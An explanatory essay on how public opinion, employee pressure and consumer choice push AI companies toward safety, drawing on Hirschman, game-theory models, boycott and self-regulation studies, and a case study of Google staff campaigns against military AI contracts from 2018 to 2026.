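# Public opinion, employee pressure and consumer choice as incentives for AI companies to act safely

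## How outside and inside pressure can change what an AI company does

Public opinion, employee pressure and consumer choice are informal incentives for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) to act safely. An informal incentive is a gain or loss that a company expects from the reactions of the public, its staff or its customers, rather than from a legal penalty. A formal rule is a requirement that a public authority can enforce, such as a statute, a licence condition or an order. Formal rules do not cover much of what AI companies have promised about safety. Whether companies keep those promises depends partly on how much the public, employees and customers care, and on what they can do about it.

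The most consequential safety promises come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangers a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. A framework is one kind of voluntary commitment, a public promise about safety that no authority can enforce as such. Except where a few recent disclosure laws apply, a company can rewrite its framework.

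A company can easily make such a promise, but keeping it can be expensive. Testing takes staff and computing power, and during a two-month delay the company may lose customers to a rival that did not wait. Most of the benefit of caution also goes to people outside the company. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. A manager who sincerely believed in a promise when the company made it may find a year later that dropping it would be more profitable. Unless the company would keep its promise out of conviction alone, something has to make dropping it unprofitable.

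### Exit and voice

People who dislike what an organisation does can leave it, or they can stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in a 1970 book. Customers exit by cancelling and employees exit by resigning. Voice means trying to change a company's conduct by speaking out, petitioning or protesting.

Customers can usually leave a company easily (exit), while complaining (voice) takes time and effort, and each person has a reason to let others do it. Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay reconsidering his earlier book, argued that voice becomes more attractive when the public interest is at stake, because people who campaign for a public cause often find the campaigning worthwhile in itself. In his examples, people stop buying food that tastes worse or cars that are ugly, but they protest when food or cars are unsafe. If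 AI follows this pattern, a chatbot that becomes duller will quietly lose subscribers, while a company that abandons a safety promise will face petitions. Hirschman added that the desire for public action is unstable and comes in sudden bursts, which makes it poorly suited to a danger that needs regular attention.

Customers have the easiest exit. An individual subscriber can switch chatbots in minutes, but a business that has built its software around one company's model would have to redo much of that work. Hirschman expected buyers in that position to argue with a supplier before leaving it. A company learns little from easy departures, because it cannot tell whether a subscriber left on principle or let a credit card lapse. Hirschman wrote of the "bareness and blankness of silent exit", and pointed out that a firm may not even notice that its customers are unhappy. If every supplier is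 equally unsatisfactory, unhappy customers switch from one to another, and each firm gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones.

Employees know more about a company than its customers do, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. They can object in a meeting, sign an open letter or resign, with or without a public explanation. Fear of retaliation, such as dismissal or loss of pay, pushes people towards silence. Resignations also leave fewer critics inside the company. Hirschman cited a study of rural Italy before the First World War in which labour militancy was lower in provinces with more emigration. By analogy, a company whose most worried researchers have all resigned may face less internal argument afterwards, even though each resignation harmed the company at the time.

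As citizens, people have no exit. Someone who has never used a chatbot is still exposed to whatever a powerful model makes possible, but has no subscription to cancel. Citizens can only use voice, by voting, protesting, writing to legislators or answering polls. A 1966 survey of Columbus, Ohio, found that black residents, whom segregated housing kept from moving, were more likely than white residents of similar status to respond to neighbourhood problems with political action, so a lack of exit can strengthen voice. With AI companies, however, citizens' voice works mostly indirectly, through the chance that a government will act. That chance depends on salience, which is how much an issue affects people's decisions when they vote, buy or choose a job, as distinct from what they tell a pollster.

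All of this assumes that people can tell when something is wrong. Hirschman accepted that when sellers know far more than buyers, as with medical services and complex drugs, neither exit nor voice protects buyers well, and some public intervention or self-policing by sellers is needed. AI safety looks like an extreme case, because subscribers cannot tell from using the product whether the company ran the tests it promised.

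### A simple cost model

Suppose a company is deciding whether to adopt a safety measure, say an extra round of testing before a release. The measure costs C, counting both the money spent and the sales lost to delay. If the company skips it, there is a probability d that people outside will notice the failing and attribute it to the company. This is the chance of detection. Three losses then follow. L is the profit lost with departing customers and S is the cost of departing staff. R stands for the added risk of regulation multiplied by what that regulation would cost. A company that cares only about expected profit adopts the measure when

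C < d × (L + S + R)

In an invented example, a safety measure would cost a company $60 million. If the company skipped it and this became public, 500,000 subscribers, each worth $200 in profit, would leave, a loss of $100 million. Twenty researchers would resign at a cost of $5 million each, another $100 million. The chance of a rule that would cost the company $1 billion would rise by five percentage points, adding an expected $50 million. The company therefore has $250 million at stake. If d, the chance that the failing becomes public, is 0.1, the expected loss is $25 million and the company skips the measure. If d is 0.5, the expected loss is $125 million and the company adopts it. The decision changes at d = 0.24, where the expected loss equals the cost of the measure.

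Critics who want to change this company's behaviour can make people angrier or make failings easier to spot. If d stays at 0.1, the losses would have to grow from $250 million to more than $600 million before the measure paid for itself. Raising d to 0.25 would also make the measure pay for itself, without any extra anger. A large boycott movement can therefore fail if the company expects nobody to find out, while a modest one can succeed if journalists, whistleblowers and external evaluators (organisations outside the company that test its models or review its safety practices) are exposing failings. A published safety framework also helps a little, since outsiders can compare the company's conduct with what the framework says.

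The groups also depend on each other. Even at d = 0.5, customers and staff would each cause an expected loss of only $50 million, which is less than the measure costs, but together they would cause an expected loss of $100 million.

Real failings vary widely in how visible they are. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened in May 2024, when Google began showing short AI-written answers to searches and one advised adding glue to pizza sauce. A post about it went viral, newspapers picked it up, and Google adjusted the feature. Anybody could read the bad answer, so d was close to 1. If a company quietly shortened its tests of whether its AI helps people make biological weapons, the public would have nothing similar to see.

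The formula leaves out several factors. Managers may follow their own convictions rather than the arithmetic when deciding whether to adopt a measure. A competitor that releases first raises C, and one that advertises its caution raises L by giving unhappy customers an alternative. Customers may also leave because a measure makes a product slower or more restrictive, which gives the company a reason not to adopt it. Using a single d for everyone is too crude, because staff often learn of a skipped test long before outsiders do. They can resign or object over something the public never hears about, and in such cases the formula understates their influence. It overstates everyone's influence when a failing becomes apparent only in a disaster, because by then it is too late to adopt the measure.

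No one has good numbers to put into it, either. Boycott research from other industries gives some idea of how large L can be, but d is nearly impossible to measure because undetected failings leave no record.

### When user trust rewards safety

The formula treats the public's reaction as fixed. In practice people decide how closely to watch a company, and the company responds to that scrutiny. Several researchers have modelled this interaction with evolutionary game theory. Each player in such a model compares its payoff with that of another player in the same role and tends to copy whoever is doing better, rather than working out the best move. The modeller then tracks which strategies spread. The Anh Han of Teesside University co-wrote four such papers published between 2024 and 2026, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

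*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models the choices of three groups. Users adopt or refuse an AI system, developers build it unsafely or pay extra to build it safely, and regulators choose whether to spend money on enforcement. In the basic version of the model, regulators that enforce always earn less than those that don't, so enforcement dies out and developers have no reason to pay for safety. Users then adopt the unsafe system unless it leaves them worse off.

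The outcome changes when users can see how good the regulators are and adopt only where regulators do their job. A lax regulator then loses the income that adoption brings, so enforcement becomes worth its cost and safe development spreads. This works only if the cost of enforcement is low. With the benefit to each group set at 4, the good outcome appeared at an enforcement cost of 0.5 but did not hold at a cost of 5. A developer in this model gains from safety when u × x × z exceeds the extra cost of building safely, where u is the penalty, x the share of users who adopt and z the share of regulators who enforce. This condition has the same form as the one in the cost model, with enforcement replacing detection. Users reward safety only indirectly here, by giving regulators a reason to penalize unsafe developers.

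How users would come to know any of this is the subject of Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, who added the media as a fourth group. When they simply assumed accurate reporting on developers, users learned to rely on the reports, developers built safely, and enforcement by regulators became unnecessary. When reporters had interests of their own, the result depended on what accuracy was worth to them. A reporter gains from a real investigation when

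y × p × (b + w) > c

Here y is the share of users who follow the reports, and p is the chance that a report written without investigation is wrong. The reporter gains a reputational reward b for being right, loses w for being wrong, and loses c by investigating. When b and w were low, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. The same researchers had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles, and developers under direct media scrutiny again mostly chose safety. This is a weak check, because a language model choosing from a table of payoffs is very different from a company.

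Correia da Fonseca and colleagues left the regulator out of their model. Users can adopt every product, refuse every product, pay for an outlet whose verdicts are usually right, or follow a free one that is no more accurate than a coin toss. The payoffs the researchers chose imply that safety is profitable for a developer when x × (2q − 1) × b exceeds its extra cost, where x is now the share of users who follow the accurate outlet, q is that outlet's accuracy and b is the value of an adoption to the developer. In their main setting q is 0.9, b is 0.4 and safety costs an extra 0.1, so safe development is profitable once about 31% of users follow the accurate outlet, even if the rest ignore the news.

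The 31% do not stay, because once most products are safe, paying for information seems wasteful and users start adopting everything. Developers who build unsafely then profit at users' expense until accurate reporting is worth paying for again, and the cycle restarts. Some populations never enter this cycle. Of 1,172,286 starting mixes of strategies, 38.6% ended with every developer building unsafely and every user refusing to adopt. In one pair of runs, starting with 50% safe developers led to lasting cycles, while starting with 45% led to this collapse.

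The newest of the four papers, *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), models this drift. The same user and developer interact ten times, and trust means checking less often. Some users check every time, while others check only about one time in four after three good experiences. In simulations, developers converged on safety when checking cost little, even though the penalty for unsafe work (0.1) was far below the cost of safety (0.5). When a check cost 0.5, compared with a benefit of 4 from a safe product, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and eventually hardly anyone adopted the product. In a second set of simulations, where players learned by trial and error from their own experience, safety withstood higher checking costs before breaking down.

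The mathematical analysis shows why checking is a fragile protection even when it is easy. If every user adopts a system without checking it, developers act safely only when the penalty for unsafe conduct exceeds the cost of safety. If the penalty is smaller, developers act safely only while enough users keep checking, and safe conduct gives users a reason to stop.

In these models, trust rewards safety when users can withdraw it and can easily and reliably learn when they should, while unconditional trust rewards the companies that spend least on safety. This is plausible, but the modellers chose the costs and benefits themselves and measured none of them at a real company. The models also have two gaps that matter a lot for frontier AI. First, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues counted only harm to the person using the product, whereas the worst dangers in safety frameworks fall on people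 who may never have used it. A user whose chatbot works well has no selfish reason to drop it because it might help a stranger commit an attack. Second, Alalawi and colleagues acknowledged that their model does not fully capture racing between companies and that its users cannot choose between products, so they cannot leave for a safer rival, as boycott organisers ask people to do. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists as open questions whether users' decisions slow AI races or speed them up, and how public scandals change developers' incentives.

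### Five tests for the cases

Theoretical models can show that pressure could change what a company does, but finding out whether it has requires looking at actual cases. A company that changes course after a protest may have done so for other reasons. Five questions help to distinguish a concession (a change in conduct that a company makes in the direction its critics demanded) from a coincidence or a gesture.

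1. Did the demand come first? What counts is the date of the decision, which may be months before the announcement. If the company had settled on the change before anyone asked for it, the protest cannot have caused it, although fear of a protest might have.
2. Does the change match the demand? Staff who ask their employer to end a contract and receive a set of ethical principles have obtained something, but it is a different thing.
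3. What else could explain it? A lawsuit, a regulator's threat, a new owner, a technical problem or a product that was losing money anyway can each produce the same announcement. Legal threats are the hardest to separate out, because the scandal that angers customers usually wakes up governments in the same week.
4. Was it costly? In the terms of the cost model, a company will adopt a measure with a tiny C under almost any pressure. Giving up revenue or delaying a release is much better evidence than an apology.
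5. Did it last? Attention fades, and the cycles in the media model suggest what may come next. A change that the company reverses a year later, when fewer people are watching, bought some time and perhaps little else.

Few episodes will pass all five, and a company's own account of its motives can't settle any of them. The company may deny having yielded to avoid encouraging the next campaign, or it may credit its critics with a change it wanted to make anyway. Cases also miss some of the effect of pressure, because a company that expects an outcry may adopt a measure before anyone protests, leaving no episode to examine. They can also make pressure look more effective than it is, since campaigns that a company ignored tend to leave less of a trace than campaigns that won.

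## What boycotts, shaming and disclosure have achieved in other industries

Researchers have measured some of the results of campaigns to make food, clothing and chemical companies behave better. About a quarter of US boycotts that national newspapers cover win a concession. The best-studied voluntary safety scheme, in the chemical industry, produced no measurable fall in pollution. The campaigns with the clearest successes asked for changes that outsiders could count, such as higher wages or fewer caged animals.

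### Why boycotted companies give in

Brayden King of Northwestern University has done much of the statistical work on boycotts. For *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), he searched five national newspapers for boycotts of publicly traded companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005, and found 133, with 189 targets. Drawing on earlier studies, including his own, he estimated that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. Such counts miss boycotts that newspapers didn't cover, which probably did worse.

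Some of the concessions cost companies little. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a black man with the company's logo in gold on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement, which cost it very little, but it also announced a 35% increase in its budget for spending with minority businesses.

Lost sales don't seem to be the main reason companies give in to boycotts. In *Do Boycotts Work?* (Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, 2017), King said that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue, partly because people keep buying out of habit and partly because the protesters were often never customers, as when animal-rights activists boycott a fried-chicken chain.

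A boycott can reduce sales when buyers can easily switch products. Some Americans boycotted French wine in 2003 because France opposed the Iraq war. Chavis and Leslie (2006), in *Consumer Boycotts*, estimated that at the peak, about nine weeks after the first news reports, sales were roughly a quarter lower than they would otherwise have been. About six months after the boycott began, sales were back to within 5% of normal, even though wine is unusually easy to boycott, since the label names the country and shops sell plenty of alternatives.

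Investors also react to boycotts. King used the previous 239 days of trading to estimate how each company's shares would normally have moved with the market, then compared this with how they moved on the day the boycott was announced and the day after. Across 177 targets, the average shortfall was 0.46%, or $460 million for a company worth $100 billion. On each new day of coverage, the shares did 0.63 percentage points worse for every article that had already appeared. These are averages over very noisy data, and King's full model explained only 19% of the variation in the initial reaction.

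King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that companies were more likely to concede to a boycott when it received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had already declined. Companies near the top of *Fortune* magazine's reputation ranking received 4.4 times as much follow-up coverage as unranked ones. King suggested that a damaged image can make it harder to keep employees and suppliers and can lead to regulation. In the cost model, bad publicity would therefore raise S and R even if L barely changed. However, the link between coverage and concessions may partly reflect reporters' interest in boycotts that already look likely to succeed.

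Companies can also respond to a boycott by publicising their good works, which is easier than conceding. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) counted press releases about good works, such as charitable gifts and environmental programmes, from 221 boycott targets. The average rose from 2.4 in the six months before a boycott to 3.4 in the six months after, and the increase was larger when the boycott got more coverage. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott. An AI company that responds to criticism of its testing by announcing a grant for schools would fit this pattern.

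### Sweatshop campaigns and Indonesian wages

In the 1990s activists attacked Nike, Reebok and Adidas over pay and conditions at their suppliers in Indonesia. In the same years the Indonesian government, under pressure from the United States, sharply increased the minimum wage. *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005) used factory data from 1990 to 1996 to separate the two influences, comparing plants in districts where the three brands had suppliers with plants elsewhere. It attributed a 35% rise in unskilled workers' real wages to the minimum wage increase, and a further 20% rise at the targeted plants to the campaigns.

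Higher wages might have led plants to cut jobs. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), an earlier version of the research, found that the campaigns did not reduce unskilled employment, although the minimum wage did. Targeted plants were more likely to close, but the surviving ones hired enough people to offset the lost jobs. The final version, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), again found large wage gains and no significant effect on employment, but also lower profits, less investment and more closures among smaller plants.

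The study is better evidence than a list of concessions because it has a comparison group and measures money that workers received. The companies' suppliers made a costly change, but the law did more than the campaigns and also covered factories that activists didn't know about.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Disclosure, unlike a boycott, doesn't require anyone to organise customers. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and within a month the county had passed an ordinance requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but diners hadn't seen the results, and a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its score. Once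 the grades were displayed, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B, and average inspection scores also rose by about 5%.

The study became famous for a third finding, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected data for many more years and concluded that the evidence does not support this finding. Southern California had suffered a record salmonella outbreak shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness was going to fall anyway. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to neighbouring counties without grades, they found the same apparent effect. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply of the same title, maintained that admissions fell compared with central and northern California, but accepted that the difference from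 the rest of southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too, which is possible, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores. The grades seem to have changed where people ate and how kitchens scored, but nobody has shown convincingly that fewer people fell ill. Scores can also rise without better hygiene. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious problems, including grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York.

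### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30% a decade earlier. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes of practice that every member had to adopt.

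Andrew King (a different researcher from the King cited earlier) and Lenox reported in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the scheme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution limits. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association with the chief executive's signature. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for failing to comply, partly because competition law limits how far rival companies may punish each other.

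Lenox told The Duke Chronicle (2002) that in a sample of 1,500 chemical companies, members of the self-regulation scheme had cut pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. That comparison could be unfair if the companies that joined were those that found pollution hardest to reduce. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They used factors that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect the plant being studied, such as clean-air rules at the company's other plants. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7–9% higher than it would have been outside the scheme, a difference larger than the industry's normal improvement in a year.

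King and Lenox warned that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen". Before it exists, outsiders can learn something from how each company responds to criticism. Once every company has adopted the same code, the careless ones are harder to identify. Responsible Care resembles an AI company's safety framework in that the company writes the targets, assesses its own performance and decides what happens if it falls short.

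Both studies of pollution used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which US plants must report how much of each listed chemical they release. This disclosure might itself reduce pollution by embarrassing the worst plants. Average toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, fell by about 6% a year between 1990 and 2001. It is unclear whether disclosure caused this, because every plant in the sample was reporting, which leaves no comparison group, and federal air standards required many plants to install better equipment in the same period.

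### Self-regulation under threat of a law

In 2000, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett proposed a theory of why companies regulate themselves. People who want a law have to spend time and money to get it. A company can keep them from trying by voluntarily making enough of the changes they want that the rest aren't worth the effort.

Informal pressure gets much of its strength from the formal rule that might follow. Suppose a law would be worth $50 million to its supporters, and a campaign certain to win it would cost them $20 million. If the company voluntarily does something worth $31 million to them, the law would add only $19 million, so they don't campaign. They are no worse off, since the law would have left them $30 million ahead after the cost of the campaign. If the campaign cost $40 million, the company would need to offer only $11 million, and if it cost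 more than $50 million, the company would not need to offer anything. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this on toxic releases and found that companies cut them more where conservation groups had more members, which the researchers took as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation.

The theory assumes that people can judge what the voluntary measure is worth. With Responsible Care they mostly could not, and a company could get the political benefit of joining without doing the work. Andrew King concluded in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. The US nuclear industry came closer to this. Its self-regulatory body twice gave its assessment of a member to the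 government regulator, which made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care added outside certification after 2002.

Restaurant hygiene grade cards are a smaller example. Some cities in Los Angeles County took months to make the cards compulsory, but hygiene there improved nearly as much in the meantime as it did under compulsory posting, perhaps because owners expected the rule to apply to them soon. Maricopa County in Arizona adopted a voluntary scheme in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) reported that only 58% of inspections there led to a posted grade.

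### Cage-free eggs as a model for AI campaigns

Some AI safety advocates want to copy the groups that persuaded food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Their permanent staff negotiate with one company at a time and turn to protests and bad publicity if it refuses. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds such work, credited advocates with about 3,000 new corporate animal-welfare policies in ten years. By his count, almost 1,000 companies had gone cage-free, or 88% of those whose deadline for doing so had passed.

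That rate is high for mostly voluntary promises, though the figure comes from a supporter and leaves out pledges that were not yet due. Some companies also had legal reasons to comply. In 2018, for example, California voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens.

Cost may be the biggest difference from AI. A former campaigner at The Humane League, one of the main groups, made an argument similar to the cost model, noting that cage-free eggs add only a limited amount to the price of one ingredient. An AI developer that delays a model could lose its place in a race it believes is worth trillions of dollars, so the pressure needed might be enormous. The campaigner later became less sure, because if a small lead is worth that much, a scandal that distracts the company for a month or makes a few key researchers leave is also unusually costly. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest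 that campaigners should expect more success with demands that cost companies little, such as publishing test results, than with a halt to development.

The findings on publicity apply better to AI companies. King found that boycotts get attention when the target is famous and the press follows it closely, as is true of the leading AI companies. In 2017 he also wondered whether there were so many controversies that they were drawing attention away from each other, in which case a company might do best to wait for the next one. Employee pressure is harder to judge from this research because none of these studies measured what a company's own employees achieved. They therefore provide no figure for petitions or mass resignations comparable to King's one in four.

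Consumers cannot inspect an AI model themselves. Scorecards of AI companies try to inform them, as posted hygiene grades inform diners, but a scorecard is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, warned in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that its lessons might not apply to complicated services such as health insurance. Customers of these services differ in what they want, and providers may change their behaviour to suit the grading criteria even if the criteria are wrong. AI developers would have the same temptation with any published test.

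Campaigners also need a demand that someone can check. It is easy to check whether hens are kept in cages, but a promise to "test models responsibly" can mean almost anything. Animal-welfare groups faced a similar problem with chickens bred to grow too fast, because nobody yet knew which breeds were better. They asked companies to commit to whichever breeds an independent certifier approved after finishing its research. An AI company could likewise promise to run and publish whatever tests a trusted outside body later selects. The promise would mean little unless that body was independent of the companies and had enough access to their models to tell whether they had kept it.

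## Google staff and military AI, 2018 to 2026

The longest-running case of employee pressure on an AI developer is the campaign by Google's staff against military uses of their work. It began with a win in 2018, when Google gave up a Pentagon contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped the promise in 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose".

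### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage, partly to help find targets. Google joined it in 2017 without telling most of its staff, who learned of it early in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt an enforceable policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned, according to press reports. On 1 June 2018 managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people.

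The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* gives the staff all the credit in its headline, and they probably deserve most of it. Managers defended the contract at first. Leaked emails showed that they expected it to grow from about $9 million to as much as $250 million a year, so they weren't already planning to drop it, and no lawsuit or regulator was forcing them to. But staff did not get everything they asked for. Google let the contract run to its end, and Pichai wrote that the company would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

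The concession also cost Google little. Even $250 million a year would have been less than 0.2% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, which was about $137 billion in 2018. Later that year, Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some of the security certifications that the contract required, and might well have lost anyway.

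The contract was small, and staff had a lot of leverage. Few people could do advanced AI research, rival companies were competing to hire them, and many had joined Google believing they would be doing good. They could organise on company mailing lists, and newspapers were linking Google to drone strikes. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who described this kind of leverage as never "very direct". It worked by making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth, which is also how pressure works in the cost model.

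The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, such as the software company Palantir, so the staff had changed what Google did but had not kept the technology from the military.

### How the pledge ended

The 2018 principles allowed a good deal of military business, which Google pursued. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. In 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

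In April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and California to protest against Nimbus. Google dismissed 28 people, and about 20 more in the following days. Managers said the protesters had disrupted other people's work. Organisers replied that some of those dismissed had not taken part, and former employees filed a complaint of unlawful retaliation with the US labour regulator. Google responded much more harshly than it had to the Maven petition, though a sit-in is also more disruptive.

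By then, it had become harder for Google staff to organise. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that the company cracked down on internal communication afterwards, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. Her account appears in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* by Nolan (2026), a reporter with the same surname.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles and replaced them with promises of human oversight, testing and respect for international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post, writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should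 therefore work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

According to Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Hassabis then told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind at the time, pointed out the contradiction on an internal channel, where many colleagues also expressed disappointment. Turner was right that the statements conflict, because many weapons are legal, so a promise to respect international law is much weaker than a promise not to build weapons.

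The pledge had lasted six years and eight months, and for most of that time Google probably lost little by keeping it. But in 2024 OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all opened their models to US defence work, and keeping the pledge could now shut Google out of a growing market.

### The 2026 agreement with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In response, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

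On Monday 27 April more than 560 Google employees published a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified work. According to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*, they warned that the wrong decision could badly damage Google's reputation and business. Google amended its existing Pentagon contract the same day to make Gemini, its main family of AI models, available on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Managers had never clearly told staff about the negotiations.

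The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, including some from directors and vice presidents. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in the spring of 2018 and has about 190,000 now, so the share who signed a letter fell from nearly 5% in 2018 to about 0.5%. Some of the fall may be because employees didn't know about the letter, since the DeepMind researcher who gave Nolan the number of signatures said that some colleagues had not heard of it.

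Outsiders know about the contract mainly from leaks. Under its terms, Google's technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it apparently requires the company to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. But OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and other clauses might undermine that guarantee.

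Google defended itself by saying that it was supplying commercial models on standard industry terms. A spokesperson called this "a responsible approach to supporting national security", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. The spokesperson also said that Google still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

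There are serious arguments for Google's position. Voters can't remove Google's managers as they can a government, so it is not obvious that a company should be able to veto lawful military operations. A democracy whose best AI companies refuse to help its armed forces may be at a disadvantage against countries that can compel their companies to help. Judging by Maven, the Pentagon would also turn to another supplier, possibly a less careful one, if Google refused.

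These are better arguments for working with the military than for accepting these particular terms. Anthropic was also willing to supply the Pentagon, but fell out with it over two limits that Google says it believes in. The word "lawful" excludes less than it seems to, because US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance. If Google has to loosen its filters on request, its safety measures depend on the customer's consent.

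The government's treatment of Anthropic also changed Google's incentives. In the cost model, the threat of regulation gives a company a reason to be careful. But here the government was the customer, it wanted fewer limits, and it had just shown that it would punish a company for insisting on them. If Google had refused, it could have lost far more than one contract.

In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. No known staff campaign had demanded this, so it doesn't count as a concession to staff, though managers may have had Maven in mind. The withdrawal suggests that Google will still turn down a project that is plainly a weapon, even though it no longer controls how the military uses its general-purpose models.

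### Turner's campaign inside Google DeepMind

Turner had started trying to stop the agreement two months before the open letter. His longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), explains why he did not rely on large numbers of staff. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, because a few people who are very hard to replace do much of the most valuable work. He thought Pichai might listen if about ten of them were ready to leave, and that one might be enough if it was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project.

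Dean and Hassabis had both signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a private petition to Dean, and in the same weeks staff at Google and OpenAI published a joint letter. In March Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic in its court case. Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee the Pentagon's use of the models. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never answered Turner. Senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't sign, but Turner learned from a group chat late at night that it had signed.

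Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the agreement by threatening to resign and did not make the threat. He admits this is a guess. He reasons that a threat from Dean would have won at least one binding limit, and the contract seems to have none. But Dean may have threatened to leave, and Pichai may have decided that defying the Pentagon would be worse than losing him. Dean left Google by early August, but nothing public connects his departure with the contract.

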